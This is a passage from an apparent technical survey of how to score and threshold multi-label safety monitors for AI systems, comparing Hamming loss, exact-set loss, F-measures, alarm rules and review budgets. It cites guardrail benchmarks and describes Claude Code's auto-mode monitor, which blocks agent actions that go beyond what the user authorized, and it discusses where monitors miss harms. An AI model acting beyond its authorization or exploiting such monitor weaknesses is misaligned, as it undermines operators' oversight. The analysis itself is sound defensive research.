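Zhang and colleagues published a harder test in June 2026. It has 1,000 conversations between users and AI models, each paired with three policies. Level 0 policies have 16 rules on average, and each rule applies independently. Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules. Level 2 has 33 rules on average and uses invented concepts, so that models can't rely on what they already know about safety. The average conversation breaks 5.5 to 6.8 rules, depending on the level.

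The models either read the whole policy and listed every broken rule, or judged one rule at a time. The table shows how often two of the models found exactly the right set of broken rules, excluding cases they refused to assess.

| Model | Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
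| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline between Levels 0 and 1 to exceptions and conditions, but longer policies would lower the scores even without them. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5.5's scores on whole policies would imply a per-rule accuracy of 96.2% at Level 0, 96.4% at Level 1 and 94.0% at Level 2. The number of rules could therefore explain its entire drop from Level 0 to Level 1, but not the drop to Level 2. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same calculation gives 94.3% at Level 0 and 87.3% at Level 1, so that model did get worse at judging rules.

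A monitor can get the whole set right without deciding on every rule at once. The safeguard model did far better at Level 1 when it judged rules separately. Part of this gain comes from the test's design. Zhang and colleagues supplied each rule together with the relevant parts of the policy, so the model no longer had to find the exceptions itself. Separate judgments also helped GPT-5.5 at Level 1 but lowered its score by about six points at Level 0.

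Exact match can also favor monitors that report few violations. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues tested monitors on DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations, of which 276 break no rule. A monitor that never reported anything would get 50.8% of the sets exactly right. A model called Laya scored 49.9% while detecting only 2.25% of the violations, although its software had cut off part of the input in every example. The smallest version of AdaGuard detected 76.4% of the violations but scored 44.9%, because it also raised many false alarms.

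The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On Feng and colleagues' own test set, where half the examples break no rule, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite beat GPT-5.2 on exact match, 61.0% to 52.7%. GPT-5.2 led on F1 over all rule decisions, 56.5% to 51.2%. It found 78% of the broken rules, compared with Gemini's 42%. The 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard beat both models on both measures, with 77.1% exact match and an F1 of 74.1%.

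Most real traffic is presumably harmless, so a monitor that flags nothing would score far above 50% on exact match. Exact match therefore has the same weakness as Hamming loss on rare harms. An operator who uses it should at least compute it separately for harmful and harmless messages.

### Losses between Hamming and subset

With 14 categories, one mistake costs 0.07 under Hamming loss and 1 under subset loss. Hüllermeier and colleagues define two families of losses that fill the space between these extremes. Let e be the number of categories that the monitor decided wrongly. The *binomial loss* has a parameter k, a whole number from 1 to m:

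binomial loss = 1 − C(m − e, k) / C(m, k)

The loss is the probability that a randomly chosen group of k categories contains at least one mistake. It equals Hamming loss when k = 1 and subset loss when k is the total number of categories. With 14 categories and k = 7, the loss is 0.50 for one mistake and 0.77 for two.

The *polynomial loss* allows finer adjustment, through a parameter α of at least 1:

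polynomial loss = 1 − ((m − e) / m)^α

It equals Hamming loss for α = 1 and approaches subset loss as α grows.

Neither family prevents the empty report on the worked message. With k = 2, the expected binomial loss is 0.60 for reporting nothing, 0.68 for all three harms and 0.73 for violence alone. Under the polynomial loss, the best report changes from violence alone to nothing at an α of about 1.5. Both families depend only on the number of mistakes, so they penalize a missed harm and a false alarm equally. Hüllermeier and colleagues suggest giving more weight to groups with many applicable labels, but leave that for future work.

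A loss between Hamming and exact-set doesn't always produce a report between theirs. In a five-label example from Hüllermeier and colleagues, the best report is labels 1 and 4 for k = 1 and labels 3, 4 and 5 for k = 2 or 3. For k = 4 it is labels 1 and 2, which reverses all five decisions made at k = 2 or 3.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler compromise for scoring. Their *rule matching rate* averages four pass-or-fail tests. The strictest requires an exact match, and the loosest allows missed rules and wrongly reported rules to each reach 30% of the number of rules actually broken. If a conversation breaks six rules, a report that misses one and wrongly adds another passes two of the four tests and earns half credit. Over the three levels, GPT-5.5 averaged 54.2% on this measure and 34.9% on exact match.

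The intermediate losses are also useful for diagnosis. Hüllermeier and colleagues compare two predictors on three labels. One gets each label right independently with probability 0.8, and the other gets all three right half the time and all three wrong the other half. Their subset losses are almost the same, at 0.488 and 0.5, but their Hamming losses are 0.2 and 0.5. A plot of the loss against k shows such differences. On nine benchmark datasets, label powerset generally improved relative to separate classifiers as k rose.

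Hüllermeier and colleagues also tested whether a monitor judged by one loss should use another to make its decisions. Their predictor found the nine training examples most similar to a new item, then chose the label set with the lowest average loss against those examples' label sets. They tried every k for making the prediction and every k for scoring it, on five datasets. When predictions were scored by subset loss, predicting with Hamming loss was always one of the two worst choices. But on two of the datasets, predicting with subset loss was the worst choice, and an intermediate k did better.

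One likely reason is that all nine neighbors may have different label sets, so no set is the most common. The two datasets were small, with 645 examples of bird sounds and 194 of flags, but each contained more than 100 distinct label sets. Safety monitors have a similar shortage of examples, since most possible label sets will rarely or never appear in their training data.

The number of categories also matters. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, derived upper limits on a trained model's exact-set error. The limit grows at most in proportion to the number of labels if the model trains on a substitute for Hamming loss, and with the square root of that number if it trains on a substitute for exact-set (subset) loss. The gap is small when there are few labels, and Wu and Zhu offer this as the reason training on Hamming loss then often matches or beats training directly for exact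 sets.

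## The case for the F-measure

When most traffic is harmless, both Hamming loss and subset loss reward a monitor for staying silent. The F-measure can remove that reward, because it leaves correct silences out of the count. For one harm over a whole test set, it is

F = 2 × true alarms / (actual cases + alarms raised)

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0, however many harmless messages it passes correctly.

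The earlier detector, which finds 900 of 1,000 rare cases in a million messages and raises 9,990 false alarms, has an F of 1,800 / 11,890, or about 0.15. A silent monitor has an F of 0, so the detector beats it on this measure, although its Hamming loss is worse. Another million harmless messages, all passed correctly, would halve the detector's Hamming loss but leave its F unchanged.

Long lists of categories have a similar effect. If the worked message had 11 more categories, none of which could apply, the expected Hamming loss of reporting violence alone would fall from 0.393 to 0.084, while its expected F would stay at 0.37.

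### The best report for one message

The F-measure can also score a single message. The table shows what each report on the worked message would score under each possible truth.

| Report | No harm (0.40) | Violence, weapons (0.21) | Violence, extremism (0.21) | All three (0.18) | Expected F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| violence | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.370 |
| violence, weapons | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.459 |
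| all three | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1 | **0.516** |

Reporting all three harms is best. If the message is harmless, the second and third false categories add no loss beyond that of the first. If the message is harmful, one extra category adds a loss of only 0.2.

The best report can therefore change abruptly. If the probability of no harm rose from 0.40 to 0.47 and the harmful sets kept the same relative probabilities, the best report would change from listing all three harms to listing none.

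The F-measure comes from information retrieval, where a user wants the relevant documents and doesn't care how many irrelevant ones the system left out. A broad report suits similar safety work, such as collecting everything a reviewer should check. It is less suited to automatic action, because on this message all three flags are wrong with probability 0.40.

### How far other decision rules fall short

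On the worked message, the best report under Hamming loss has an expected F 0.146 below the maximum, and the best report under subset loss has an expected F 0.116 below it. Waegeman and colleagues call this shortfall *regret* and look for its largest possible value.

With more than two categories, the regret of Hamming decisions can exceed the worst case of 0.5 given by their theorem. Suppose a message involves violence alone with probability 0.49, weapons and extremism with probability 0.49, and no harm with probability 0.02. Each category has a marginal probability of 0.49, so the Hamming rule reports nothing, for an expected F of 0.02. Reporting all three harms gives about 0.64, so the regret is about 0.62.

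For subset loss with m categories, where m is more than two, the worst-case regret is

m(2m² − m − 2) / ((2m − 1)(m² + m + 4))

This is about 0.49 for three categories and 0.91 for 14, and approaches 1 as the number of categories grows. The worst case for 14 categories spreads the probability almost evenly over 107 label sets: the empty set and every set with at least 12 harms. If the empty set is slightly more probable than each of the others, the exact-set rule outputs "no harm" for a message that almost certainly contains at least 12 harms. That output has an expected F of about 0.01, compared with 0.92 for reporting all 14 harms.

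A rule designed for the F-measure can also fail if it wrongly assumes that the categories are independent. Suppose a message has no harm with probability 0.85 and all 14 harms with probability 0.15. Each harm then has a marginal probability of 0.15. If the harms were independent, at least one would probably be present, so the rule would report all 14. That report actually has an expected F of 0.15, compared with 0.85 for an empty one. Waegeman and colleagues proved that the regret from wrongly assuming independence can also approach 1 as the number of categories grows.

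These are extreme cases, and real messages rarely look like them. They do rule out treating one loss as a safe stand-in for another.

### An exact algorithm

With 14 categories, comparing every possible report with every possible set of true categories takes about 268 million calculations per message. Waegeman and colleagues found a way to identify the best report with far fewer calculations.

The difficulty lies in the denominator of F, which contains both the number of true categories and the number of reported ones. If the size of the report is fixed at k, the denominator no longer depends on which categories the monitor chooses. Each category then makes its own separate contribution to the expected F:

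Δ(i, k) = the sum of 2 × P(y | x) / (s + k) over all label sets y that contain category i

Here s is the number of categories in y. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each report size k from 1 to m, calculate the contribution of every category.
2. Keep the k categories with the largest contributions. Their sum is the best expected F for a report of that size.
3. For the empty report, use the probability of no harm.
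4. Choose the report with the highest expected F among these m + 1 candidates.

For the worked message, the contributions are:

| Report size | Violence | Weapons | Extremism | Best expected F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.516 |

To calculate the contributions, the monitor needs to know how likely it is that category i applies and that exactly s categories apply in total. There are m categories and m possible values of s, which makes m² probabilities, plus the probability of no harm. For 14 categories that is 197 numbers, while the full joint distribution has 16,383. (For three categories the algorithm needs ten numbers and the joint distribution only seven, so the saving appears only with longer lists.)

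For each harm, the algorithm needs the probabilities of how many other harms occur with it, but not of which ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore place the F-measure between Hamming loss and subset loss in how detailed the required probabilities are.

Marginal probabilities are not enough, in general, to find the report with the highest expected F-measure. Waegeman and colleagues give two distributions over four labels, both with marginal probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In one, exactly one label always applies, and the best report is the first label alone. In the other, either no label applies or the first applies with exactly one of the others, and the best report is empty.

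The best report may omit the most probable category. In a 12-label example from the same paper, the best report contains only one label, with probability 0.39, and omits another with probability 0.40. The omitted label always occurs with several others, so reporting it alone would earn little credit.

A monitor such as GLiGuard, which gives one score per category, does not supply the extra probabilities. Its developers would need to add an output for each category that estimates how many harms are present when that category applies. Otherwise the operator has to assume that the categories are independent. The best report then consists of the most probable categories, and the operator only has to decide how many to include.

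### Why the exact algorithm doesn't always win

Waegeman and colleagues compared four decision rules on standard datasets. In one experiment, all four rules used the same trained classifier chain, a model that predicts labels one at a time, taking earlier labels into account. The table gives the average F per item, in percent.

| Dataset (number of labels) | Hamming rule | Exact-set rule | F rule assuming independence | Exact F algorithm |
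|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (6) | 62.7 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Yeast (14) | 61.8 | 63.4 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Enron (53) | 52.6 | 55.7 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Mediamill (101) | 51.2 | 45.0 | 55.4 | 55.2 |

Replacing the Hamming rule with the exact F algorithm raised the F-measure by 4 to 10 points without retraining, but the exact algorithm did worse on the other losses. On Yeast, it got 84.7% of label sets wrong, against 76.3% for the exact-set rule, and its Hamming loss was 22.5%, against 19.6% for the Hamming rule.

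The two F rules were much closer to each other, and neither won everywhere. On Enron, the independence rule led by 47.5 to 44.4 with a model that looked up the ten most similar training examples, but the exact algorithm led by 61.0 to 56.9 with a separate regression model for each label. In a 2012 competition on classifying biomedical articles, where the team came second, its independence method scored 0.533 and its best chain with the exact algorithm scored 0.531.

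The exact algorithm is optimal when its probabilities are correct, but it has to estimate about m² of them from the same data that the independence rule uses to estimate m, which adds error. Simulations by Waegeman and colleagues support this explanation. When 25 labels strongly depended on each other, the exact algorithm performed clearly better. When the labels were independent, the two rules performed alike, except that the exact algorithm could do slightly worse on small samples.

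Safety data resemble the small samples more than the large ones, because examples of messages with several harms are scarce. So for most operators, switching to any F rule is likely to matter more than which F rule they choose, provided they want to maximize F per item.

### Per item, micro and macro

Operators often judge monitors by other versions of F, which call for other decisions.

| Version | Calculation | Best decision rule |
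|---|---|---|
| Per item | F for each message, then the average over messages | the exact algorithm, one message at a time |
| Micro | one F for all category decisions pooled together | one threshold shared by all categories |
| Macro | F for each category, then the average over categories | a separate threshold for each category |

The rules for micro- and macro-F apply to large amounts of traffic. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows that macro-F splits into one independent problem per category if each category has its own classifier. Micro-F doesn't split this way, but *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) shows that a single shared threshold is enough.

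Suppose 10,000 messages contain 1,000 cases of a common harm and 10 of a rare one. For the common harm, the monitor finds 900 cases and raises 100 false alarms, which gives an F of 0.90. The scores then depend on what it does about the rare harm:

| Rare harm | Micro-F | Macro-F |
|---|---|---|
| all 10 cases missed | 0.896 | 0.450 |
| all 10 found, no false alarms | 0.901 | 0.950 |
| every message flagged | 0.152 | 0.451 |

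When the monitor can detect the rare harm, macro-F more than doubles, while micro-F barely changes. This difference is the usual argument for macro-F. Macro-F was the official measure in a 2026 competition on detecting harmful Arabic prompts. *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes one of the entries, calls it appropriate for imbalanced data because it weights all seven categories equally.

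Macro-F gives every label equal weight, but perfecting a rare label can raise it more than perfecting a common one. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, compare a label that applies to half of all items with one that applies to a tenth. An uninformative classifier that predicts both labels for every item scores 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, for a macro-F of 0.42. Predicting the common label perfectly raises macro-F to 0.59, while predicting the rare one perfectly raises it to 0.84.

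A different problem with F per item is that it can give a high score to a monitor that flags nothing. If no message in the example contains both harms, such a monitor gets a perfect score on the 8,990 harmless messages and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.90. The F-measure is attractive because it guards against silent monitors, but when most messages are harmless, only micro- and macro-F provide this protection.

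Scoring only the harmful messages restores it but ignores false alarms on harmless ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) calculates both micro- and macro-F on unsafe samples alone, to separate how well a monitor names harms from how well it detects them. If all 100 false alarms in the example fall on harmless messages, this method raises micro-F from 0.896 to 0.942 when the monitor misses the rare harm. The score would still be 0.942 if the monitor raised a false alarm on every harmless message, so an operator who uses this method needs a separate measure of false alarms.

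The terms "micro-averaging" and "instance-averaging" are not fully standard. *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (2019) proves that the two are equivalent, but it defines both by averaging over the whole population before taking the ratio. Waegeman and colleagues calculate F for each message first, and under that definition the two are equal only when the number of true categories plus the number of reported ones is the same for every message.

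### A threshold at half the best score

For one category over a large amount of traffic, the best threshold has a simple form. Let A be the number of actual cases, R the number of alarms and T the number of correct alarms, so that F = 2T / (A + R). Now consider one more alarm, on a message whose probability of containing the harm is p. It increases R by 1 and T by p on average, so the new score is

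2(T + p) / (A + R + 1)

Adding a message with probability p raises F if p is above T / (A + R), which is half the current F. The monitor should therefore add messages in order of decreasing probability until the next message's probability is no more than half the current F. F is then at its maximum, and the threshold is half that maximum.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F is half the best achievable F. Since F is at most 1, the threshold is never above 1/2. In the example message, violence has a probability of 0.60, so under macro-F it is always flagged. Weapons, at 0.39, is flagged if the best achievable F for weapons is below 0.78.

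The rule seems circular, since the operator needs the best score to find the threshold and the threshold to find the best score. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, gives an equation that settles both:

threshold × share of messages with the harm = average excess of the scores over the threshold

Scores below the threshold have zero excess. The left side rises with the threshold and the right side falls, so a simple search finds the solution. If the scores are calibrated, their average estimates the share of harmful messages, so the search can use ordinary unlabeled traffic. Training and calibrating the monitor still require labels, and Chzhen proves that estimating the probabilities is the harder part.

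This kind of threshold depends on the other messages. Suppose a message has a 0.30 probability of belonging to the weapons category. If the best F for weapons is 0.50, the threshold is half that, 0.25, and the monitor should report the message. If an upgrade makes clear cases easier to recognize and raises the best F to 0.80, the threshold rises to 0.40 and the monitor should no longer report the same message, even though its probability is still 0.30. Someone whose message triggers an alarm would find it hard to see why the monitor's performance on other people's messages should determine whether theirs is reported.

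### What the threshold does to rare, hard harms

The rule works worst when a harm is rare and the monitor can't detect it. Suppose a harm occurs once in 1,000 messages and the monitor gives every message the same score, 0.001. Flagging every message yields an F of about 0.002. The threshold is half of that, just below 0.001, so the best policy under macro-F is to flag every message. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds for any uninformative classifier, however rare the label.

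In the table above, flagging all 10,000 messages for the rare harm raised macro-F only from 0.450 to 0.451 and produced 9,990 false alarms. With micro-F, by contrast, the shared threshold is about 0.45 in this example, so a monitor that can't recognize the rare harm never reports it.

Lipton and colleagues saw the problem in practice when they assigned index terms to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853. When they set thresholds to maximize macro-F, their system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The threshold for "Platypus" was about 0.0002. The resulting low F for these terms would have been obvious with only one label, but averaging over thousands of labels hid it. They noticed nothing unusual when they maximized micro-F instead.

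Choosing the threshold by trial on labeled data does not reliably solve the problem. With the uninformative monitor and the harm that occurs once in 1,000 messages, the top-scoring message may happen to contain the harm. Flagging only that message then gives a higher F than flagging everything, unless the test set has about a million messages or more. Luck can therefore push the threshold to either extreme. Lipton and colleagues simulated this with a million samples per run and found that, for rare labels, the chosen threshold often flagged almost nothing, although flagging everything had the higher expected F.

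An operator can prevent both outcomes by setting a minimum precision for each category, or by switching a category off until the monitor can recognize it. Either step requires the operator to decide how many false alarms are acceptable rather than only maximize the F-measure.

### The implied price of a miss

The F-measure's appeal is that nobody has to state what a miss costs. Yet any threshold implies a cost ratio, according to the earlier formula a / (a + b). If the threshold is half the best F, a miss counts as much as 2/F − 1 false alarms:

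| Best achievable F | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 99 |

The penalty for a miss depends on how well the monitor can detect the harm, not on how severe the harm is. A mild harm that is hard to recognize may get a penalty of 99, while an easily recognized bomb plot gets 1.2. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove the general version of this link in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning*. Maximizing a score such as micro-F is equivalent to minimizing a sum of penalties over the categories, but those penalties depend on the best achievable score.

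The weight that the F-measure gives a miss relative to a false alarm can differ considerably between categories within one monitor. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has a macro-F of 0.556 over seven categories, with category scores from 0.384 to 0.775. If those were the best achievable scores, a miss would count as much as 4.2 false alarms in the weakest category and 1.6 in the strongest.

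Defenders of the F-measure can reply that it has a weighted form:

F_β = (1 + β²) × T / (β² × A + R)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and β = 1 gives the ordinary F. Chzhen proves that the best threshold is the best achievable F_β divided by 1 + β². With β = 2, the threshold can't exceed 0.2, so a miss always counts at least four times as much as a false alarm.

This answers only part of the objection. If the best F₂ is 0.90, a miss counts as much as 4.6 false alarms, and if it is 0.30, as much as 15.7. The operator can raise this ratio by increasing β, and can choose a different β for each category, but the ratio still changes whenever the monitor or the traffic changes. An operator who can say even roughly how many false alarms a miss is worth does better to set the threshold directly from that estimate.

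The case for the F-measure is stronger when one test has to serve many operators who weigh missed cases and false alarms differently. It then gives a usable ranking that doesn't reward monitors for flagging nothing, as long as the test uses micro- or macro-F and includes harmless messages. Even then, Lipton and colleagues point out that precision and recall reported separately are more informative than F alone. Two monitors can both have an F of 0.60 when one finds nearly every case but raises many false alarms, and the other misses half the cases but is usually right when it flags a message.

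### F1 scores that measure different things

Which of two models has the higher F1 can depend on how the score is averaged. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Llama Guard 3 on safety labels alone and another, ThinkGuard, on labels with written explanations. They tested both on BeaverTails, a collection of exchanges that human annotators labeled with one or more harm categories. The label-only version had the higher F1, 83.7% to 82.3%, but ThinkGuard had the higher macro-F1, 76.4% to 75.4%. Wen and colleagues suggest the label-only version may be weaker on rare or subtle violations.

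The same comparison also scores monitors on two different tasks. WildGuard outputs only a verdict of safe or unsafe, so Wen and colleagues counted it as correct whenever the verdict was right. The other monitors also had to name the right categories for unsafe exchanges. WildGuard's F1 of 78.9% therefore comes from an easier test than the original Llama Guard 3's 64.5%, and part of that gap may come from harms that Llama Guard 3 detected but put in the wrong category. ThinkGuard beat WildGuard under the stricter rule, so its 3.4-point lead may understate its advantage in detecting harm.

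## The case for one alarm on any harm

Hamming loss, subset loss and the F-measure all score a monitor on the categories it reports, but many systems act only on whether there is any harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that decides whether to block potentially damaging actions before Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, takes them. The default policy has more than twenty block rules in four groups, which include destroying or leaking data and weakening security. Whichever rule applies, the monitor blocks the action, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do its task.

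If the monitor blocks a data leak but cites the wrong rule, all three measures penalize the report even though the data never leave the company. The category still helps the agent choose its next step and an auditor understand the decision. But if every harm leads to the same action, the target loss should measure the consequences of that action.

### When to raise the alarm

Let q be the probability that at least one harm applies:

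q = 1 − P(no harm | x)

The earlier cost rule for a single category also works for "any harm". If a false alarm costs a and a miss costs b, the monitor should raise the alarm when

q > a / (a + b)

If some harms are worse than others, b is the average cost of a miss, given that the message is harmful.

For the worked message, q is 0.60, so the monitor should raise the alarm if a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad. Under subset loss, the best report was empty because the 0.60 was split among three label sets. Splitting doesn't change q, so an operator can divide one category into ten and the alarm will still go off.

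The same probability is enough when the operator can also escalate a message to a person. Suppose a review costs r and the reviewer always decides correctly. Passing the message costs q × b, blocking it costs (1 − q) × a, and a review is the cheapest option when

r / b < q < 1 − r / a

If a miss counts as much as 50 reviews and a wrong block as much as 10, the monitor should escalate messages with q between 0.02 and 0.90 to a person. For the message in the worked example, the expected loss, measured in reviews, is 1 if a person reviews it, 4 if the monitor blocks it and 30 if the monitor lets it through.

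### Why overlap matters

A monitor that gives one score per category does not supply q, because q depends on how the categories overlap. Suppose three categories each have a probability of 0.3:

| How the categories overlap | Probability of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| nested (here, all three always occur together) | 0.30 |
| independent | 0.657 |
| mutually exclusive | 0.90 |

If a false alarm and a missed harm are equally bad, the monitor should let the message pass in the first case and raise the alarm in the other two, even though the three scores are the same in all three cases.

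In general, q is at least the largest marginal probability and at most the sum of the marginal probabilities, or 1 if the sum is higher. This range widens with the number of categories. If 14 categories each have a probability of 0.05, q can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.70, and it is 0.51 if the categories are independent.

For the worked message, the largest category score, 0.60, equals the probability of any harm because every harmful label set includes violence. Assuming the categories are independent would give about 0.85. If a false alarm were three times as bad as a miss, the alarm threshold would be 0.75, and a monitor using the independence estimate would raise an alarm even though the true probability is below the threshold.

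### How monitors combine their scores

The most common shortcut is to use the highest score. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, studied whether language models give more harmful answers when they can consult documents. They counted an answer as unsafe under ShieldGemma if any of ShieldGemma's four policy scores exceeded 0.5. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares the highest ShieldGemma score with 0.5, which always gives the same verdict as checking whether any score exceeds 0.5. *AERIC* (2026) also uses the highest score, including to check answers while a model is still writing them.

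This shortcut can miss harm even when every score is accurate, because the largest marginal probability is the lowest possible value of q, the probability of at least one violation. If all four policies score 0.4, the answer passes, even though q is 0.87 if the policies are independent.

But combining categories also adds up their false alarms. If each of 14 categories wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless messages, the combined alarm sounds on 14% of them. Zaratiana and colleagues tried adding to GLiGuard a second override for 11 kinds of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The override raised F1 on SimpleSafetyTests from 97.7 to 98.7 but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation benchmark from 69.0 to 66.9, and the average over five benchmarks fell from 87.7 to 87.3.

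An operator can control the accumulated false alarms by choosing the cutoff for the combined score. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares monitors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The paper's monitor caught 78.6% of harmful requests when a high score in any of 14 categories counted, and 75.3% when only the score for the correct category did. The largest differences were in sexual content and illegal activities, which overlap with neighboring categories such as sex crimes and fraud. If a system only blocks requests, catching one under a neighboring category is as good as catching it under the correct one.

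A monitor can also avoid combining scores by judging each text against a single broad definition of harm, as the IBM monitor presented in *Granite Guardian* (2024) can. This estimates q directly, without assuming anything about how the harms overlap. The single score is also easier to calibrate, since examples of every harm count toward it. If 14 equally rare harms never occur together, a sample with ten cases of each contains 140 harmful messages to calibrate against.

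The question has to be broad, though. When IBM compared its monitor with ShieldGemma, it asked ShieldGemma only about "dangerous content", and none of the three ShieldGemma models flagged more than 29.5% of the harmful items. Some of the missed items may involve harms that the question didn't cover.

Developers can instead model the overlap, as R²-Guard does with logical rules that connect the categories. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses no probabilities. A language model predicts the immediate and later consequences of an agent's proposed action and lists the policies that action would violate. A fixed rule turns that list into one risk score. If every proposed action scores above a threshold, the agent has to revise its plan. The score measures severity, so the cost formula can't set the threshold, and the operator has to choose it by trial.

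### When almost every alarm is false

Serious harms are very rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some messages fall into more than one group, so between 0.05% and 0.09% fall into at least one.

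Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of harmful messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are true. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items hide this. *HazardAuditor* (2026) tests its monitor for computer-using agents on 3,200 safe and 3,200 unsafe queries, and 96% of the monitor's alarms were correct. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.2% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

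Anthropic reduces false alarms by checking in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, and a slower check with written reasoning runs only on the actions the filter flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user authorized. It did not report what share of alarms were true. The table applies the measured error rates to the same assumed frequency of harm, 1 in 10,000.

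| Monitor | Harm detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms per million | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 10,100 | 0.9% |
| HazardAuditor | 81.3% | 3.4% | 33,800 | 0.2% |
| Claude Code, fast filter only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 85,100 | 0.1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 4,100 | 2.0% |

A monitor can be useful even if few of its alarms are true. The monitor in the example is worth running if a miss is more than about 111 times as bad as a false alarm, and how bad a false alarm is depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent usually just retries with another approach, and the system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With both stages, there would be about 48 false alarms for each true one, which may be tolerable if each leads only to a retry but not if each takes up a person's time.

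People also get worse at reviewing when nearly everything they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. In each session, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

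If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harms, the expected loss from escalating the message in the worked example rises from 1 review to about 27. Blocking the message then becomes the best choice, with an expected loss of 4 reviews.

### Ranking under a fixed review budget

An operator often can't say how bad a miss is but knows how many messages the staff can read. The monitor can then rank messages by q and send that many from the top to reviewers. If the probabilities are correct, no other selection of the same size contains a greater number of harmful messages on average. The scores don't have to be calibrated, as long as they put the messages in the right order.

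The review budget limits what any monitor can achieve. If 100 of a million messages are harmful and reviewers can read 1,000, even a perfect ranking will give them 900 harmless ones.

Overlap between categories is still a problem when messages are ranked. Suppose one message scores 0.5 in a single category and another scores 0.3 in each of three. Ranking by the largest score puts the first message ahead. Assuming the categories are independent puts the second ahead, because its probability of containing at least one harm is then 0.657. The correct order depends on whether the three harms tend to occur together.

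If harms differ in severity, the operator should rank by expected damage instead. When the damage from several harms adds up, expected damage is each category's probability times its damage, summed over all categories. The operator then needs only the marginal probabilities, not how often harms occur together.

A ranking also requires scores that distinguish between the most suspicious messages. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a monitor that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The reasoning monitor gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-alarm rate was limited to 1%. Confident mistakes are also a problem because they go to the top of the queue. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard made substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence than their own LLaDA-Guard,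 although Qwen3Guard ranks harmful content well.

With a fixed review budget, the alert threshold rises and falls with traffic. On a quiet day, reviewers read messages that are almost certainly harmless, and during an attack, messages that would normally reach them go unread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer and deciding in advance what happens when alerts exceed it. The system can slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The guidance also recommends planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

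### Alert volumes in an agent monitor

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, report how many alerts a monitor that checks for several types of failure can produce. They ran an AI financial auditing system 220 times on synthetic documents. Their monitors checked whether its results were correct, whether it followed the proper procedure, and whether it used too much time or computing power. Some checks examined a single run, while others compared runs or looked for faults in how the system's parts fit together.

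The monitors produced 10,453 findings, or about 48 per run. Sending every finding to a person would have overwhelmed reviewers. Boston and colleagues instead used fixed rules to assign each finding a severity level. Under these rules, 243 findings, about one per run, went to people and the other 10,210 went to automatic tracking. The decision about each finding was still binary, but the type of failure helped determine it as well as explain it.

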